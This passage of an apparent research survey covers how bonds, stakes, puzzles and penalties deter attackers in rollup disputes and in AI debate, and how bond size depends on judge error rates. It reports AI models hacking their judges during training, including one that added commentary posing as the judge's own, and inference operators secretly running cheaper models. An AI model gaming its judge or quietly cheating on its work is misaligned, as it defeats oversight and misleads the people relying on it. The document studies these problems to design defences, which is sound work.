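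Suhyeon objected that an attacker gets little direct profit from delaying other people's withdrawals. If so, a bond could deter most attackers even if it were smaller than the damage they could do. But some attackers may have other motives. Nehab and colleagues mention extortion and a rival's wish to ruin a rollup's reputation, neither of which has much to do with the interest users lose. The 3,600 ETH bond in BoLD covers the worst case, but it ties up a great deal of honest participants' money in every ordinary week.

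### Proving the whole claim

If an attacker forces enough disputes, the honest side may do better to stop arguing and prove its entire claim. Shoup starts with an estimate that a zero-knowledge proof of one Ethereum block cost about nine cents in April 2025. Arbitrum's blocks are smaller, and an hour's claim covers fewer than 15,000 of them, so proving them all would cost about $150. He multiplies this by ten because some Arbitrum programs do more computation than their fees reflect. With the fee for checking the proof, his total is about 0.8 ETH per claim.

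A full proof costs as much as ten disputes at 0.08 ETH each. In Shoup's hybrid design, the honest side therefore fights the first few challengers one by one and switches to a full proof if there are ten or more. It never has to put up more than about 1.8 ETH, including a bond of 0.16 ETH, even if the attacker has three million ETH. Fighting just two opponents through all 21 rounds in Dave would cost more than that.

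Proving every claim in advance would remove the need for disputes, but at 0.8 ETH an hour it would cost about $14 million a year. Shoup's design requires paying for a proof only when somebody attacks. It still needs the usual waiting period, because an attacker might block the proof from reaching Ethereum. It also depends on complicated software to produce proofs, and Shoup suggests keeping a group of trusted people who could step in if that software failed.

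Other developers are moving in the same direction. According to a reply to Shoup's post, the rollup BOB already used a similar design called Kailua. Optimism, which develops another large rollup, released tools for zero-knowledge disputes on 3 December 2026. Cryptured's *Optimism releases tools for zero-knowledge dispute proofs* (2026) cautions that the release isn't evidence of any change to withdrawals on Optimism's main network.

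This suggests a way to protect AI debate against attrition without requiring a large bond. When a machine can check the answer to a question, the honest side can cap its costs by producing a proof. It would still have to defend every disputed claim that rests on human judgement.

### Who can afford to take part

Delphi Digital's *Dispute Resolution Comparison for Optimistic Rollups (ARDC Research Deliverable)* valued a 3,600 ETH bond at $13.4 million, an amount that prevents almost every individual from posting a competing claim. Anyone can still run the software that checks claims and raises an alarm.

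Arbitrum's answer is to let people pool deposits. Anyone can set up a contract on Ethereum that collects deposits for a particular claim and posts the claim once there is enough money. Contributors don't have to trust each other, because each can run the computation to check the claim, and the contract returns their money if the claim wins. They have about 6.4 days to raise the funds. Pooling would be harder in a debate about a disputed question of judgement, because contributors couldn't verify the answer by running a program and would have to bet on the judge's decision.

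Bonds this large also make sense only when a great deal of money is at stake. Arbitrum's smaller rollup, Nova, held about $46 million when Arbitrum considered opening it to everyone. A $9.2 million bond would have been a fifth of that, so few people would have had reason to post it, but a much smaller bond would have made delay cheap. Nova therefore kept its list of approved participants. Arbitrum strongly recommends that other rollups built with its software do the same, even if they adopt BoLD.

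On Arbitrum One, the Arbitrum Foundation runs an honest proposer with money from the Arbitrum DAO, the organisation through which holders of Arbitrum's token govern the system. Other honest proposers can receive a fee for the interest they lose on the 3,600 ETH bond, which the Foundation calculates at no more than 108 ETH a year (3%). This is the bond's true annual cost to someone who already has the money, but most people don't. Proposers must pass an identity check to receive the fee, but not to post a claim.

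A refundable bond carries some risk even for an honest participant. Code4rena's *Arbitrum BoLD* (2024), an audit done before BoLD's launch, reported a serious flaw that would let an attacker stop honest participants from getting their old bonds back if the operators ever lowered the required bond.

### Where the lost bonds go

Giving the loser's bond to the winner can reward honest participants, but it also lets an attacker recover its own bond by playing both sides. Suppose an attacker posts a false claim with a bond of 100 ETH from one account and defends the correct claim from another. The second account wins the 100 ETH that the first loses, so the attacker delays everyone's withdrawals while paying only the transaction fees.

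Arbitrum therefore sends confiscated bonds to the DAO's treasury and offers only 1% as a bounty to people who posted challenge bonds on the honest side. An attacker who played both sides would lose at least 99 of its 100 ETH. Honest participants get their bonds back automatically. The Foundation promises to refund their transaction fees but doesn't pay for their computing, which Arbitrum estimates would cost about $2.50 for the most demanding part of a dispute.

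Optimism's design, as Delphi Digital described it, is more vulnerable to this trick because a successful reply earns the bond behind the move it defeats. The system delays the payout so that an owner can intervene if the money is going to the wrong person. Delphi Digital found it unclear how anyone would notice that two accounts belonged to the same attacker.

Optimism also requires a bond for every move. The bond starts at about 0.08 ETH and grows by about 9.5% with each level of the dispute, reaching 60 ETH at level 73, so long disputes are expensive for both sides. Nehab and colleagues calculate that honest defenders would need at least 51% as much money as the attacker.

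Refunds don't help an honest side that runs out of money partway through a dispute, because it must pay the bonds and fees before it is repaid. A cost ratio of 6.46 is therefore reassuring only if the honest side's members can raise more than 15% of the attacker's budget within days.

### The verifier's dilemma

Bonds deter false claims only if somebody checks the claims. If proposers are always honest because they fear losing their bonds, checking never finds a false claim. Participants then have a reason to stop checking, and once enough of them stop, cheating becomes worthwhile again. This problem is called the *verifier's dilemma*.

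Suppose it costs a dollar to check a claim, and a participant would lose $1,000 if a false one became final. Checking is worthwhile only if there is at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the claim is false and that nobody else will catch it. Each participant therefore has less reason to check when more people might be checking.

Arbitrum cites a study by researchers at Offchain Labs, the company that developed BoLD. The study found that without a reward for checking, the only equilibrium is mixed, meaning that some participants choose at random whether to check or cheat. If honest participants receive a reward for checking, an equilibrium in which every participant makes a fixed choice becomes possible.

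A reward for checking has to go to participants who checked, but those who stay silent look the same whether they checked or not. *Looking for Attention* (2025) proposes random attention tests to tell them apart. BoLD has none so far, but Arbitrum suggests that later versions could include them. For now, BoLD relies on people with money on the rollup having enough at stake to keep watching.

The dilemma is milder in a two-sided AI debate, because training rewards the second debater for finding errors in the first one's argument. It could return in a debate open to volunteers, particularly if a large bond had deterred most dishonest arguments.

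### Paying to block a reply

An honest participant with enough money can still lose if its replies never reach the referee. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (Berger, Felten and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who pays the people assembling Ethereum's blocks to leave those replies out. In each block, the honest side bids to include its next move and the attacker bids to exclude it. The higher bidder wins and pays its bid.

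Suppose the dispute lasts for *n* blocks and the honest side must get *m* moves through. It can split its budget into *m* equal bids and keep offering one until it has won *m* times. The attacker has to match that bid in all but *m* − 1 of the blocks, so it can be sure of winning only if its budget is at least

(*n* − *m* + 1)/*m*

times the honest side's. A week contains about 50,000 blocks, and a dispute in BoLD takes up to 60 honest moves, so the ratio is about 832. Against an attacker willing to spend $10 billion, roughly everything it could have stolen from Arbitrum One, the honest side would need $12 million. It could bid up to $200,000 for each move.

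The honest side may need less money than this. About 2% of blocks come from people who use Ethereum's default software, which includes the transactions with the highest fees regardless of bribes. To keep a reply out of one of these blocks, the attacker would have to fill almost the entire block with its own transactions, which would cost about 60 times as much as the reply. Berger and colleagues calculate that the honest side would then need $5.6 million. If around 20 people could each add transactions to a block, the attacker would have to bribe all of them, and the honest side would need less than $1 million.

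The long waiting period provides most of this protection. By the same formula, if disputes lasted one day instead of a week, the honest side would need about $84 million. But the longer period also makes every honest user wait a week to withdraw. The same tradeoff would apply to an AI debate with a short deadline if an attacker could pay to keep replies from the judge.

### No real attack so far

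Neither Arbitrum's documentation nor Shoup's analysis reports a case of an attacker posting a false claim and losing a large bond. In the discussion of Shoup's post, Suhyeon said of these halving games that "it's really not happening". The cost ratios and safe bond sizes are therefore predictions based on theory and estimated fees, much as LOCKSS's results came from simulations.

The lack of attacks is only weak evidence that the bonds work. An attacker on Arbitrum One would also face its Security Council, a small group that, according to Bankless, can override any decision at any time. *Arbitrum’s $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks* (Brooks, 2026) reports that the council used its emergency powers to recover about $30 million linked to a hack. That case did not involve a disputed claim, but it shows potential attackers that they might not keep the money even if they win the dispute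 game.

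## Puzzles, stakes and penalties for AI agents

Since 2025, several groups have proposed puzzles, stakes and penalties designed for AI agents. One group tested its puzzles on working agents, but the evidence for stakes and penalties still comes mostly from simulations and mathematical arguments.

### Puzzles that use up tokens

Ordinary proof of work requires computation that an attacker can hand to cheap, specialised machines. Fayolle and colleagues point out that even Anubis's documentation recommends combining proof of work with stronger checks. *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) instead targets the one component that every web agent has, a language model. Its puzzles make the model generate many tokens before the agent can use a website.

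Each puzzle is a list of clues, and the first letters of the answers spell a hidden word. An easy one has clues for the epic about the siege of Troy, the layering of social classes, a straight path in geometry, a research method of anthropologists and the study of society. The answers (*Iliad*, stratification, line, ethnography, sociology) spell "isles". Harder puzzles have ten or more clues from a wider range of subjects.

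The website prepares the puzzles in advance. It gives a language model randomly chosen words and subjects, has a model check that each puzzle is solvable, and stores the answers. Checking a reply then only requires comparing two strings.

Kumar and colleagues compared the tokens needed to create their hardest puzzles with the tokens other models used to reach a correct answer.

| Models solving the puzzles | Tokens to create a puzzle | Most tokens used to solve one | Highest cost ratio | Average cost ratio |
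|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without extended reasoning | 430 | 2,800 (Gemma 3) | 6.6 | 5.2 |
| With extended reasoning | 4,900 | 46,000 (DeepSeek R1) | 9.2 | 6.4 |

These ratios are very low for a puzzle. Making a 20-bit Hashcash stamp takes about a million times as much work as checking it. The website also has to create its puzzles before anyone solves them, so an attacker could request thousands and abandon them, like a deserter in LOCKSS. Reusing puzzles would let the website create fewer, but attackers could then share the answers. Kumar and colleagues accept that creating puzzles still costs more than they would like.

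An attacker can also choose a model that generates less reasoning. The table below uses their results on puzzles of mixed difficulty. The last column is the tokens per attempt divided by the success rate, assuming an agent that fails can try again with a new puzzle.

| Model | Success rate | Tokens per attempt | Tokens per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 61% | 4,500 | 7,400 |
| o3-mini | 57% | 4,800 | 8,400 |
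| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50% | 3,400 | 6,800 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 37% | 5,000 | 13,500 |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 400 | 1,100 |
| Gemma 3 | 28% | 400 | 1,400 |

GPT-4o, which answered without extended reasoning, was right less often than o3 but needed only about a seventh as many tokens per correct answer. Requiring three correct answers in a row would narrow the gap, to about 24,000 tokens for GPT-4o and 59,000 for o3. Harder puzzles would exclude GPT-4o, but also many honest agents, since GPT-4o and o3-mini solved none of the hardest examples and o3 solved only 30%. Harder puzzles also barely increased token use per attempt, which for o3 was about 5,800 on the hard examples and 4,400 on the easy ones.

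It is less clear whether better models will need fewer tokens to solve the puzzles. The stronger o3 used about as many as o3-mini, but none of the models tested was a leading one by late 2026. If a newer model can solve the puzzles with as little reasoning as GPT-4o used, most of the computational burden disappears.

Kumar and colleagues tested two ways for attackers to adapt. Showing a model many solved examples raised its success rate by three to five percentage points. Further training on the puzzles had mixed results and didn't noticeably change the number of tokens used. They don't report testing the simpler shortcut of solving the easiest clues and using a dictionary to find the remaining letters, which might work because few English words fit eight known letters out of twelve.

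In trials with working agents, o3 and o3-mini passed on all 40 attempts. They took between two and a half and five minutes on average through a web page, and 30 seconds or less through a direct software connection. Of ten human volunteers, two succeeded without internet access and six with it, after about 11 minutes. The agents passed more easily than people did, which is the reverse of what a CAPTCHA is meant to achieve but suits a debate between AI systems.

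The gate still charges honest and dishonest agents the same. At $1 per million tokens, 46,000 tokens cost 4.6 cents. In the earlier example with a $3,000 verdict, an honest participant could barely afford that, but so could the attacker, who gained 30 cents per contribution. Kumar and colleagues expect large firms such as language-model providers to run the gates as a service. Those providers would also earn money from the tokens agents spent on the puzzles.

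### Betting on an answer

A stake can treat the two kinds of agent differently if someone can tell whose work is wrong. *Operator* (Shi and Joo, 2025) proposes a market in which AI agents back their work with money. Someone publishes a task, and an agent posts a bond and submits a result. Any other agent can challenge the result during a fixed period, usually by posting its own bond. One or more verifiers decide who is right. Verifiers also post bonds, and anyone can challenge their ruling before a new verifier. The process ends when a result or ruling goes unchallenged for a whole period.

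Shi and Joo argue that honest work is an equilibrium, meaning that no participant can do better by changing strategy alone. Their central condition is

*B* > *F*/*P*,

where *B* is the solver's bond, *F* is the cost of mounting a challenge and *P* is the estimated probability that the result contains an error. If a challenge costs $5 and there is a 10% chance of an error, any bond above $50 makes challenging profitable on average. Wrong results therefore attract challengers, and solvers avoid submitting them.

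This argument has a gap because the condition compares the bond with the challenger's costs and leaves out what the solver gains by cheating. A solver that posts a $60 bond and saves $100 by faking the work meets the condition, yet comes out $40 ahead even if it is certain to lose the bond. The bond would also have to exceed the gain from cheating divided by the chance of getting caught.

The verifier's dilemma also returns when solvers become very reliable. If only one result in 1,000 is wrong, the bond in the example has to rise from $50 to $5,000 to give anyone a reason to check. Shi and Joo suggest paying some challengers to investigate regardless of expected profit.

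Requiring challengers to post bonds discourages frivolous disputes but raises the solver's bond further. If the chance of an error is 10% and a challenger would forfeit $20 for a failed challenge, the solver's bond must exceed $230 to make challenging worthwhile. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (2026), a design for compensating people harmed by AI agents, describes the same trade-off. When both sides post equal bonds and other costs are small, a dispute pays only if the challenger is at least 50% sure of winning. If the challenger's bond were a quarter of the other side's and the winner took the loser's bond, 20% would be enough. But lowering the challenger's bond also makes it cheaper to harass honest claimants.

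Shi and Joo's equilibrium argument depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that whenever a result is wrong, at least one participant can find and demonstrate the error at a finite cost. This may not hold for obfuscated arguments in practice, and Shi and Joo accept that the protocol suits only tasks whose errors are practical to expose. The second is that a correct result carries no risk for the solver, which rules out false alarms.

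Verifiers in this scheme stay honest because a later verifier could overrule them, and they would then lose their bonds. This works only if later verifiers are likely to be right. If all the verifiers run the same language model and share its blind spots, an honest challenger loses at every level and pays more with each appeal. Shi and Joo therefore call for independent and diverse verifiers, but don't say how to measure independence or how much is enough. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) avoids the chain of appeals by relying on one trusted verifier to settle claims, an option unavailable to a debate without a trusted judge.

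Shi and Joo report no experiment. Both work at Operator Labs, so they have an interest in the protocol's adoption.

### Penalties for disagreeing with the majority

Another way to discipline verifiers is to compare them with one another. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a network of programs, language models and human experts that audits the reasoning of AI systems step by step. Auditors put up a stake. Human experts who agree with the group's verdict earn a reward, and those who disagree risk a penalty, which is more likely if their record is poor.

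Huang and colleagues assume that honest experts make mistakes 30% of the time. With a reward of 6 for agreeing and a penalty of 8 that applies to at most half of disagreements, an honest expert earns at least

0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 8 = 3

per step on average. Honest auditors can therefore profit despite frequent errors, but only if the group's verdict is always right.

In an example from Huang and colleagues, a tenth of experts are malicious, and a step passes if at least four of five experts approve it. They calculate that a sound step would pass 84.7% of the time, but their formula gives 39%. At that rate, most sound steps would fail, and the experts who had correctly approved them would risk a penalty.

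An expert could then earn more by rejecting everything unread. If all five experts have equal stakes, one who does this would agree with the verdict 84% of the time on sound steps and 98% on flawed ones, compared with only 62% and 73% for an honest expert. A different voting threshold could fix this example, but any penalty for disagreement could also punish the one auditor who spots what the others have missed. Most of the paper's authors work at universities, though the paper includes a commercialisation strategy.

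### Cheating under a shrinking stake

Agents that work continuously create another problem, because each penalty reduces the stake left for the next. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) studies services that run language models for customers. An operator could secretly run a cheaper model and keep the savings. To prevent this, the service reruns a random sample of queries and slashes part of the operator's stake if the answers don't match. The stake is often money the operator has already pledged to help secure Ethereum.

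The usual test is whether the expected penalty for cheating once is at least as large as the gain. Suppose cheating saves $1 per round, the service audits 1% of rounds, and each detection costs the operator 20% of its remaining stake. A stake of $500 just passes, since 0.01 × 0.2 × $500 = $1. But each penalty shrinks the stake, so the first detection costs $100, the second $80 and the third $64. After the first detection, the expected penalty falls to $0.80 per round while cheating still saves $1, so cheating becomes profitable.

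Shang and colleagues show that the stake must be larger than the usual test requires by a factor of at least

1 + δ*c*α/(1 − δ),

where *c* is the audit rate, α is the share slashed and δ measures how much the operator values future rounds. With one-day rounds, δ mainly reflects the chance that the operator will still be there the next day. At δ = 0.95, the stake in the example has to rise only from $500 to $519, but at 0.995 it has to be almost $700.

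They estimate that operators on three existing services could earn 1.5% to 8% more by cheating, but their own figures cast doubt on this. They put operators' stakes at 1,000 to 10,000 times the reward per round, while their calculation for a service like EigenAI, one of the three, requires stakes of only about 130 to 175 times that reward. The problem would be real for a service or debate that set its stakes close to the minimum.

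### The cost of a false alarm

Confiscating the whole stake at the first detection closes the gap. Shang and colleagues tested this in a simulator with an honest operator and several kinds of cheat:

- one that cheated at random half the time, and one that cheated periodically;
- one that cheated at the most profitable constant rate, calculated first from the theory and then by simulation;
- one that used a learning algorithm to find a good strategy;
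- one that cheated and then left, and one that kept cheating while withdrawing its stake.

Each case ran 100 times for 100,000 rounds. Under full slashing, every strategic attacker was 84% to 87% worse off than an honest operator, because getting caught also ended its future income.

However, the same rule destroys an honest operator's entire stake whenever an audit gives a false alarm. False alarms can happen because the same model may give slightly different answers on different hardware. The simulation assumed perfect audits, so its results leave out this loss. The table estimates the loss if the service audits 1% of queries and one audit in 1,000 gives a false alarm.

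| Queries answered | Expected false alarms | Chance of losing everything under full slashing | Average share of stake left if each alarm costs 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 98% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% | 82% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | over 99.9% | 14% |

Shang and colleagues say an operator may answer between 10,000 and a million queries before leaving. Partial slashing lets an operator survive a single mistake, but a busy honest operator can still lose most of its stake over that many queries. Other designs also allow such losses. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of AI agents, takes an agent's full stake by default if the agent's fault aborts a mission.

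Shang and colleagues propose a three-part compromise:

1. *More audits for suspicious operators.* The service tracks unusual answers, response times and disagreements with other operators, and audits more often as suspicion grows.
2. *Larger penalties for operators with bad records.* With their suggested settings, a newcomer loses 21.5% of its stake at the first detection and 50% of what remains at each later one.
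3. *Delayed withdrawals.* An operator that wants to leave gets its stake back gradually over 200 rounds, and the service can still slash the rest.

The compromise left some attacks profitable when the basic penalty was small. In the table, a positive figure means the attacker earned more than an honest operator.

| Basic share slashed | Cheating at the best constant rate | Cheating and then leaving |
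|---|---|---|
| 10% | +7.0% | +8.8% |
| 20% | +2.9% | −1.2% |
| 30% | 0% | −8.8% |
| 50% | 0% | −31.4% |

These simulations used the same 20% penalty as EigenAI, but they audited at least one round in five, about 20 times the rate that Shang and colleagues give for EigenAI, so they are weak evidence about what the penalty would achieve in EigenAI.

Experiments with real models give some support to the first part of the compromise. Shang and colleagues replaced answers from Qwen2.5 models with answers from cheaper versions, in nine combinations. The warning signals grew stronger as more answers were replaced, and tended to be stronger when the substitute was much cheaper.

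The second part handles false alarms badly. The rule treats any detection as proof that the operator cheats, and its formula never lowers that estimate, however many clean audits follow. After one false alarm, an honest operator would face the 50% penalty for the rest of its time on the service. A rule that allowed for audit errors could let it recover, but a cheat could recover the same way.

### Limits on disputes in a shared knowledge base

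Some penalties take away reputation or access instead of money, as in the reputation-weighted debates described earlier. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) applies this approach to a knowledge base that AI agents write and maintain together. A new entry becomes active if no agent objects within a few hours. An objection leads to a vote weighted by reputation, and an unclear result goes to an arbiter.

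Johnson designed the rules for later disputes partly to stop attrition through repeated challenges. Only agents with a good reputation can file disputes, and each can file only a limited number per period. An agent gains reputation if its dispute succeeds and loses reputation if it fails. Each entry also has a maximum number of disputes, after which the system freezes the entry and alerts an administrator. Repeated misconduct leads to warnings, rate limits, suspension and eventually a ban.

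A simulation tested the voting system with 100 agents, which included honest, lazy, malicious and malfunctioning ones and some that built up trust before exploiting it. With 40% honest agents, 82.6% of accepted entries were good, compared with 79.1% under an ordinary majority vote. With 25% honest agents, the figures were 80.7% and 74.0%. Hiding votes until everyone had voted helped most, adding more than eight percentage points in both cases. Without it, some agents copied the most reputable voter.

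The simulation did not test the limits on disputes, because no agent reached its limit in any of the 30 runs of either scenario and none was designed to harass others with disputes. Johnson says that no agent ever received a sanction, so removing sanctions changed nothing, but the results list 3.3% and 6.8% of honest or malfunctioning agents as having received serious sanctions. Because these claims contradict each other, the simulation provides no usable estimate of how often the system would wrongly punish agents.

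The limit on disputes per entry could help an attacker. Allies of a dishonest author could file weak disputes against a false entry until they had used up its quota. Honest agents would then have to wait for an administrator, even if they had found a decisive error. The allies would lose reputation, but they may accept that loss to protect the entry.

Johnson is developing an open-source version on a platform called AIngram. It would need further protection against Sybil attacks, because creating a new AI agent costs almost nothing. New agents have little voting weight and can't file disputes, but thousands of them could still outvote established agents, and a patient attacker could wait for them to earn more influence. Johnson therefore recommends charging operators to register and limiting how quickly they can create identities.

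## Pricing a debate when the judge can be wrong

The judge in an AI debate can be wrong, unlike the referee in a blockchain dispute, so organisers who confiscate bonds will sometimes keep an honest participant's bond and return a liar's. Whether any bond can work depends on how often the judge makes each mistake.

### How often judges are wrong

Elasky and colleagues measured both kinds of mistake with AI judges. In each debate, a *proposer* answered a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its answer. A *critic* running the same model agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model then ruled on whether the answer was right. Hidden tests or an answer key showed whether the ruling was correct. The table shows their published error counts as two rates.

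| Debaters and judge | Wrong answers the judge rejected | Right answers the judge rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | 53% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | 67% | 5% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | 58% | 5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | 57% | 12% |

The judges rarely rejected right answers but missed many wrong ones. When only the proposer argued, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 51% of wrong answers and Qwen3.5-35B rejected 39%. Adding a critic helped some judges a great deal.

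Critics also made mistakes that could cost an honest proposer its bond. In one debate, a critic traced a correct program by hand, left out a step and claimed that the output was wrong. It repeated the error after the proposer pointed it out.

The judges would probably do worse under attack than these rates suggest, because the proposers were trying to answer correctly and the critics were free to agree with them. An attacker would look for false claims that are hard to refute, such as those backed by obfuscated arguments, and would object to true claims.

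Human judges have done worse on some questions. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged AI-written debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as padding its arguments, using unnecessary jargon, relying on a logical fallacy or repeatedly returning to its opening facts. The judges were right about 52% of the time, and the manipulation shifted their choices by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it.

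That shift may overstate the effect of a typical trick, because Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it had swayed at least one of six AI models. They also found that accuracy was 63% when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, there were only four stories and the speaking order never changed within a story, so the gap may just reflect which stories were harder.

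*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports that people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 rose from 63.2% before a debate to 70.1% after it. The debaters could cite scientific sources. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that the accuracy of people judging alone rose from 41.3% to 57.6% on little-known scientific developments.

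### Errors that grow during training

A judge's error rates can change once AI systems learn what it accepts. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small language models to solve school mathematics problems, with another AI model's approval as the reward and no critic. The judges accepted between 16% and 56% of wrong answers at the start, depending on the pairing, and between 47% and 99% late in training. The trained models' accuracy on new problems, measured on their single most likely answers, did not detectably improve.

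Debate seems to slow this down. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on harder mathematics problems with a weaker, fixed AI judge. Without a critic, the model learned to add commentary presented as the judge's own, and was doing so in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training. The judge approved more and more answers while the model's accuracy fell.

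Kenton and colleagues then trained the same model to also act as a critic, rewarding it when the judge rejected an answer. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

### The range in which a bond works

The amounts in this example are invented. Suppose making a claim costs *c* = $0.10. A false claim is worth *g* = $10 to an attacker, and a true claim is worth *v* = $2 to an honest participant. Assume for now that both get these amounts whatever the verdict. This could be true of an attacker that only wants to use up its opponent's budget, for instance. Each claim requires a bond *B*, which its author loses with probability *d* if the claim is false and *e* if it is true.

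The attacker loses money on average if *dB* is more than *g* − *c*. The honest participant still profits if *eB* is less than *v* − *c*. A workable bond must therefore lie between

(*g* − *c*)/*d* and (*v* − *c*)/*e*.

If the judge rejects 95% of false claims and 5% of true ones, any bond between about $10.40 and $38 deters the attacker and is still affordable for the honest participant. If the judge rejects 60% of false claims and 40% of true ones, no bond does both, because deterring the attacker would take more than $16.50 and the honest participant can afford at most $4.75.

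Dividing one limit by the other shows that a workable bond exists only if

*d*/*e* > (*g* − *c*)/(*v* − *c*).

The right-hand side is about 5.2 in this example, so the judge must reject false claims more than 5.2 times as often as true ones. The better judge rejects false claims 19 times as often as true ones, and the worse judge only 1.5 times as often. A larger bond can't make up for a poor judge because it raises both participants' expected losses in the same proportion. With a flat fee, everyone pays every time, so the ratio of their expected losses is only one.

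An attacker is easier to deter if it gains only when the judge accepts its claim, because a good judge then reduces its income as well as taking its bond. The table compares the two cases. In the right-hand column, the honest participant also earns its $2 only if the judge accepts its claim. The calculation for the human judges assumes that the losing side forfeits its bond and that the judges are equally accurate about true and false claims.

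| Judge | Workable bonds if both gain whatever the verdict | Workable bonds if both gain only when the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects 95% of false claims, 5% of true ones | $10.40 to $38 | $0.40 to $36 |
| Rejects 60% of false claims, 40% of true ones | none | none |
| Qwen3.5-35B | $14.80 to $41 | $4.80 to $39 |
| Qwen3-4B | none | $7.30 to $14.50 |
| People judging COVID-19 claims | none | $4.12 to $4.35 |

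Qwen3-4B narrowly fails in the middle column, where deterring an attacker would take a bond of $17.30 and an honest participant could afford only $16.50. For bonds to work with human judges, the judges would have to be right about 84% of the time in the middle column and about 70% in the right-hand one. The people who judged COVID-19 claims only just reach the lower figure, and those who judged detective stories or little-known science fall well short of it. Bonds therefore look better suited to stopping attackers who want to win a verdict than those who want to waste everyone's time.

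The closest published version of this calculation is in *TAO* (2025), a protocol for checking that a provider has run a neural network correctly. It sets a minimum penalty for cheating and separately requires that an honest provider still profit after paying for false alarms. *TAO* concludes that organisers can always find a suitable penalty by requiring a large enough deposit, if they catch cheats more often than they wrongly punish honest providers. But this conclusion leaves out the profit requirement, which limits how large the penalty can be. The limit made no difference in *TAO*'s own tests because its stricter checks produced no false alarms. It would matter in a debate whose judge regularly rejects true claims.

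Checking only some claims saves the judge's time but requires larger bonds. If the judge examined one claim in ten at random, both limits in the first case would rise tenfold, to about $104 and $380. Honest participants would lose no more on average, but they would need ten times as much money to take part. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), which models AI agents that put up stakes, shows that a larger stake can make cheating more tempting if tying up the money costs an agent enough, because honest work becomes less profitable.

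### Setting the bond without an answer key

Organisers can measure *d* and *e* only on questions whose answers they know, and mistakes in those answers can badly distort the estimates. In an earlier experiment with programming problems, judges who had seen a debate appeared to accept 90% of wrong answers, compared with 30% for judges who saw only the answer. Elasky and colleagues traced this result to unclear instructions and faulty tests. They later found at least one flaw in 646 of the 1,140 problems. In the example, if the judge caught 70% of false claims, a bond of about $14 would be enough, but organisers who believed it caught only 10% would set the bond at $99.

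The estimates also go out of date. One of Wang's judges initially rejected 84% of wrong answers from the smaller model, but only 53% late in training. At those rates, the minimum bond would rise from about $12 to $19. For the weakest judge of the same model's answers, it would rise from about $18 to roughly $1,000. These were small judges without a critic to help them, so the figures show a risk but don't predict its size in debate. Organisers would still have to keep testing the judge with new questions, especially if participants could learn from its verdicts.

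### Using more than one judge

Organisers can lower the risk to honest participants by confiscating a bond only when several judges agree. Suppose five judges each reject 60% of false claims and 40% of true ones, and their mistakes are independent. All five would reject a false claim 7.8% of the time and a true one 1.0% of the time. Bonds between about $127 and $186 would then work, whereas no bond works with one such judge, and four would not quite be enough.

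Real judges' mistakes are unlikely to be independent. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found no significant improvement when panels of AI judges grew from three members to seven. Discussion could also spread mistakes. In seven-member panels of copies of one model, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer 16.5% of the time, while those in a wrong minority switched to the correct answer only 8.6% of the time. With mixed models, the rates were 11.1% and 27.8%. A panel that decides who loses money should therefore use different models, and probably collect their votes before any discussion.

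Relying on a judge's confidence is riskier. In the same study, human accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75.0% when the researchers kept only the most confident judgements, just over a quarter of the total. But in the detective debates, the most confident judges were right less than half the time. Rahman and colleagues also found that people were overconfident, particularly when they reported confidence above 80%.

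Another option is to charge for appeals. *Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes letting participants stake money to dispute an AI judge's decision and penalising those whose disputes fail, so that only someone with good evidence of an error would take the risk. As in Shi and Joo's market, appeals help only if whoever decides them is likely to be right. *Evidence Markets* acknowledges that the AI judge remains a central point of failure.

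### What a charge means to an AI debater

An AI system in training has no money to lose, so a charge can affect it only by lowering its reward or limiting how many tokens it can use. A flat fee for taking part would do nothing, because training favours arguments that get more reward than the alternatives, and the fee would lower the reward for every possible argument equally. A penalty therefore has an effect only if it is larger for some arguments than for others.

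Kenton and colleagues used a penalty of this kind. In early experiments with no length limit, the critic's objections grew much longer, and the critic won almost every debate because the judge was biased towards long answers. They then told the critic to stay within a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced its reward in proportion to any excess. This stopped the critic from dominating, except occasionally at the 150-word limit. They introduced the instruction and the penalty together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

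The penalty probably mattered, because training overrode another of the critic's instructions. One version of the prompt told the critic to confirm correct answers, and another to present the strongest evidence against every answer. With either prompt, training produced a critic that argued against nearly every answer, because confirming one earned less reward. Telling a debater about a charge would probably have little effect if its reward stayed the same.

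Word penalties have the same limitation as bonds. Suppose that 50 words of padding raise a critic's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, while 50 words explaining a real error raise it by 40. If a win is worth 1, a penalty of 0.2 per 50 words would discourage the padding but not the explanation. If the judge were more impressed by the padding, any penalty large enough to stop it would stop the explanation too. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their length limits sometimes prevented the critic from explaining subtle errors clearly.

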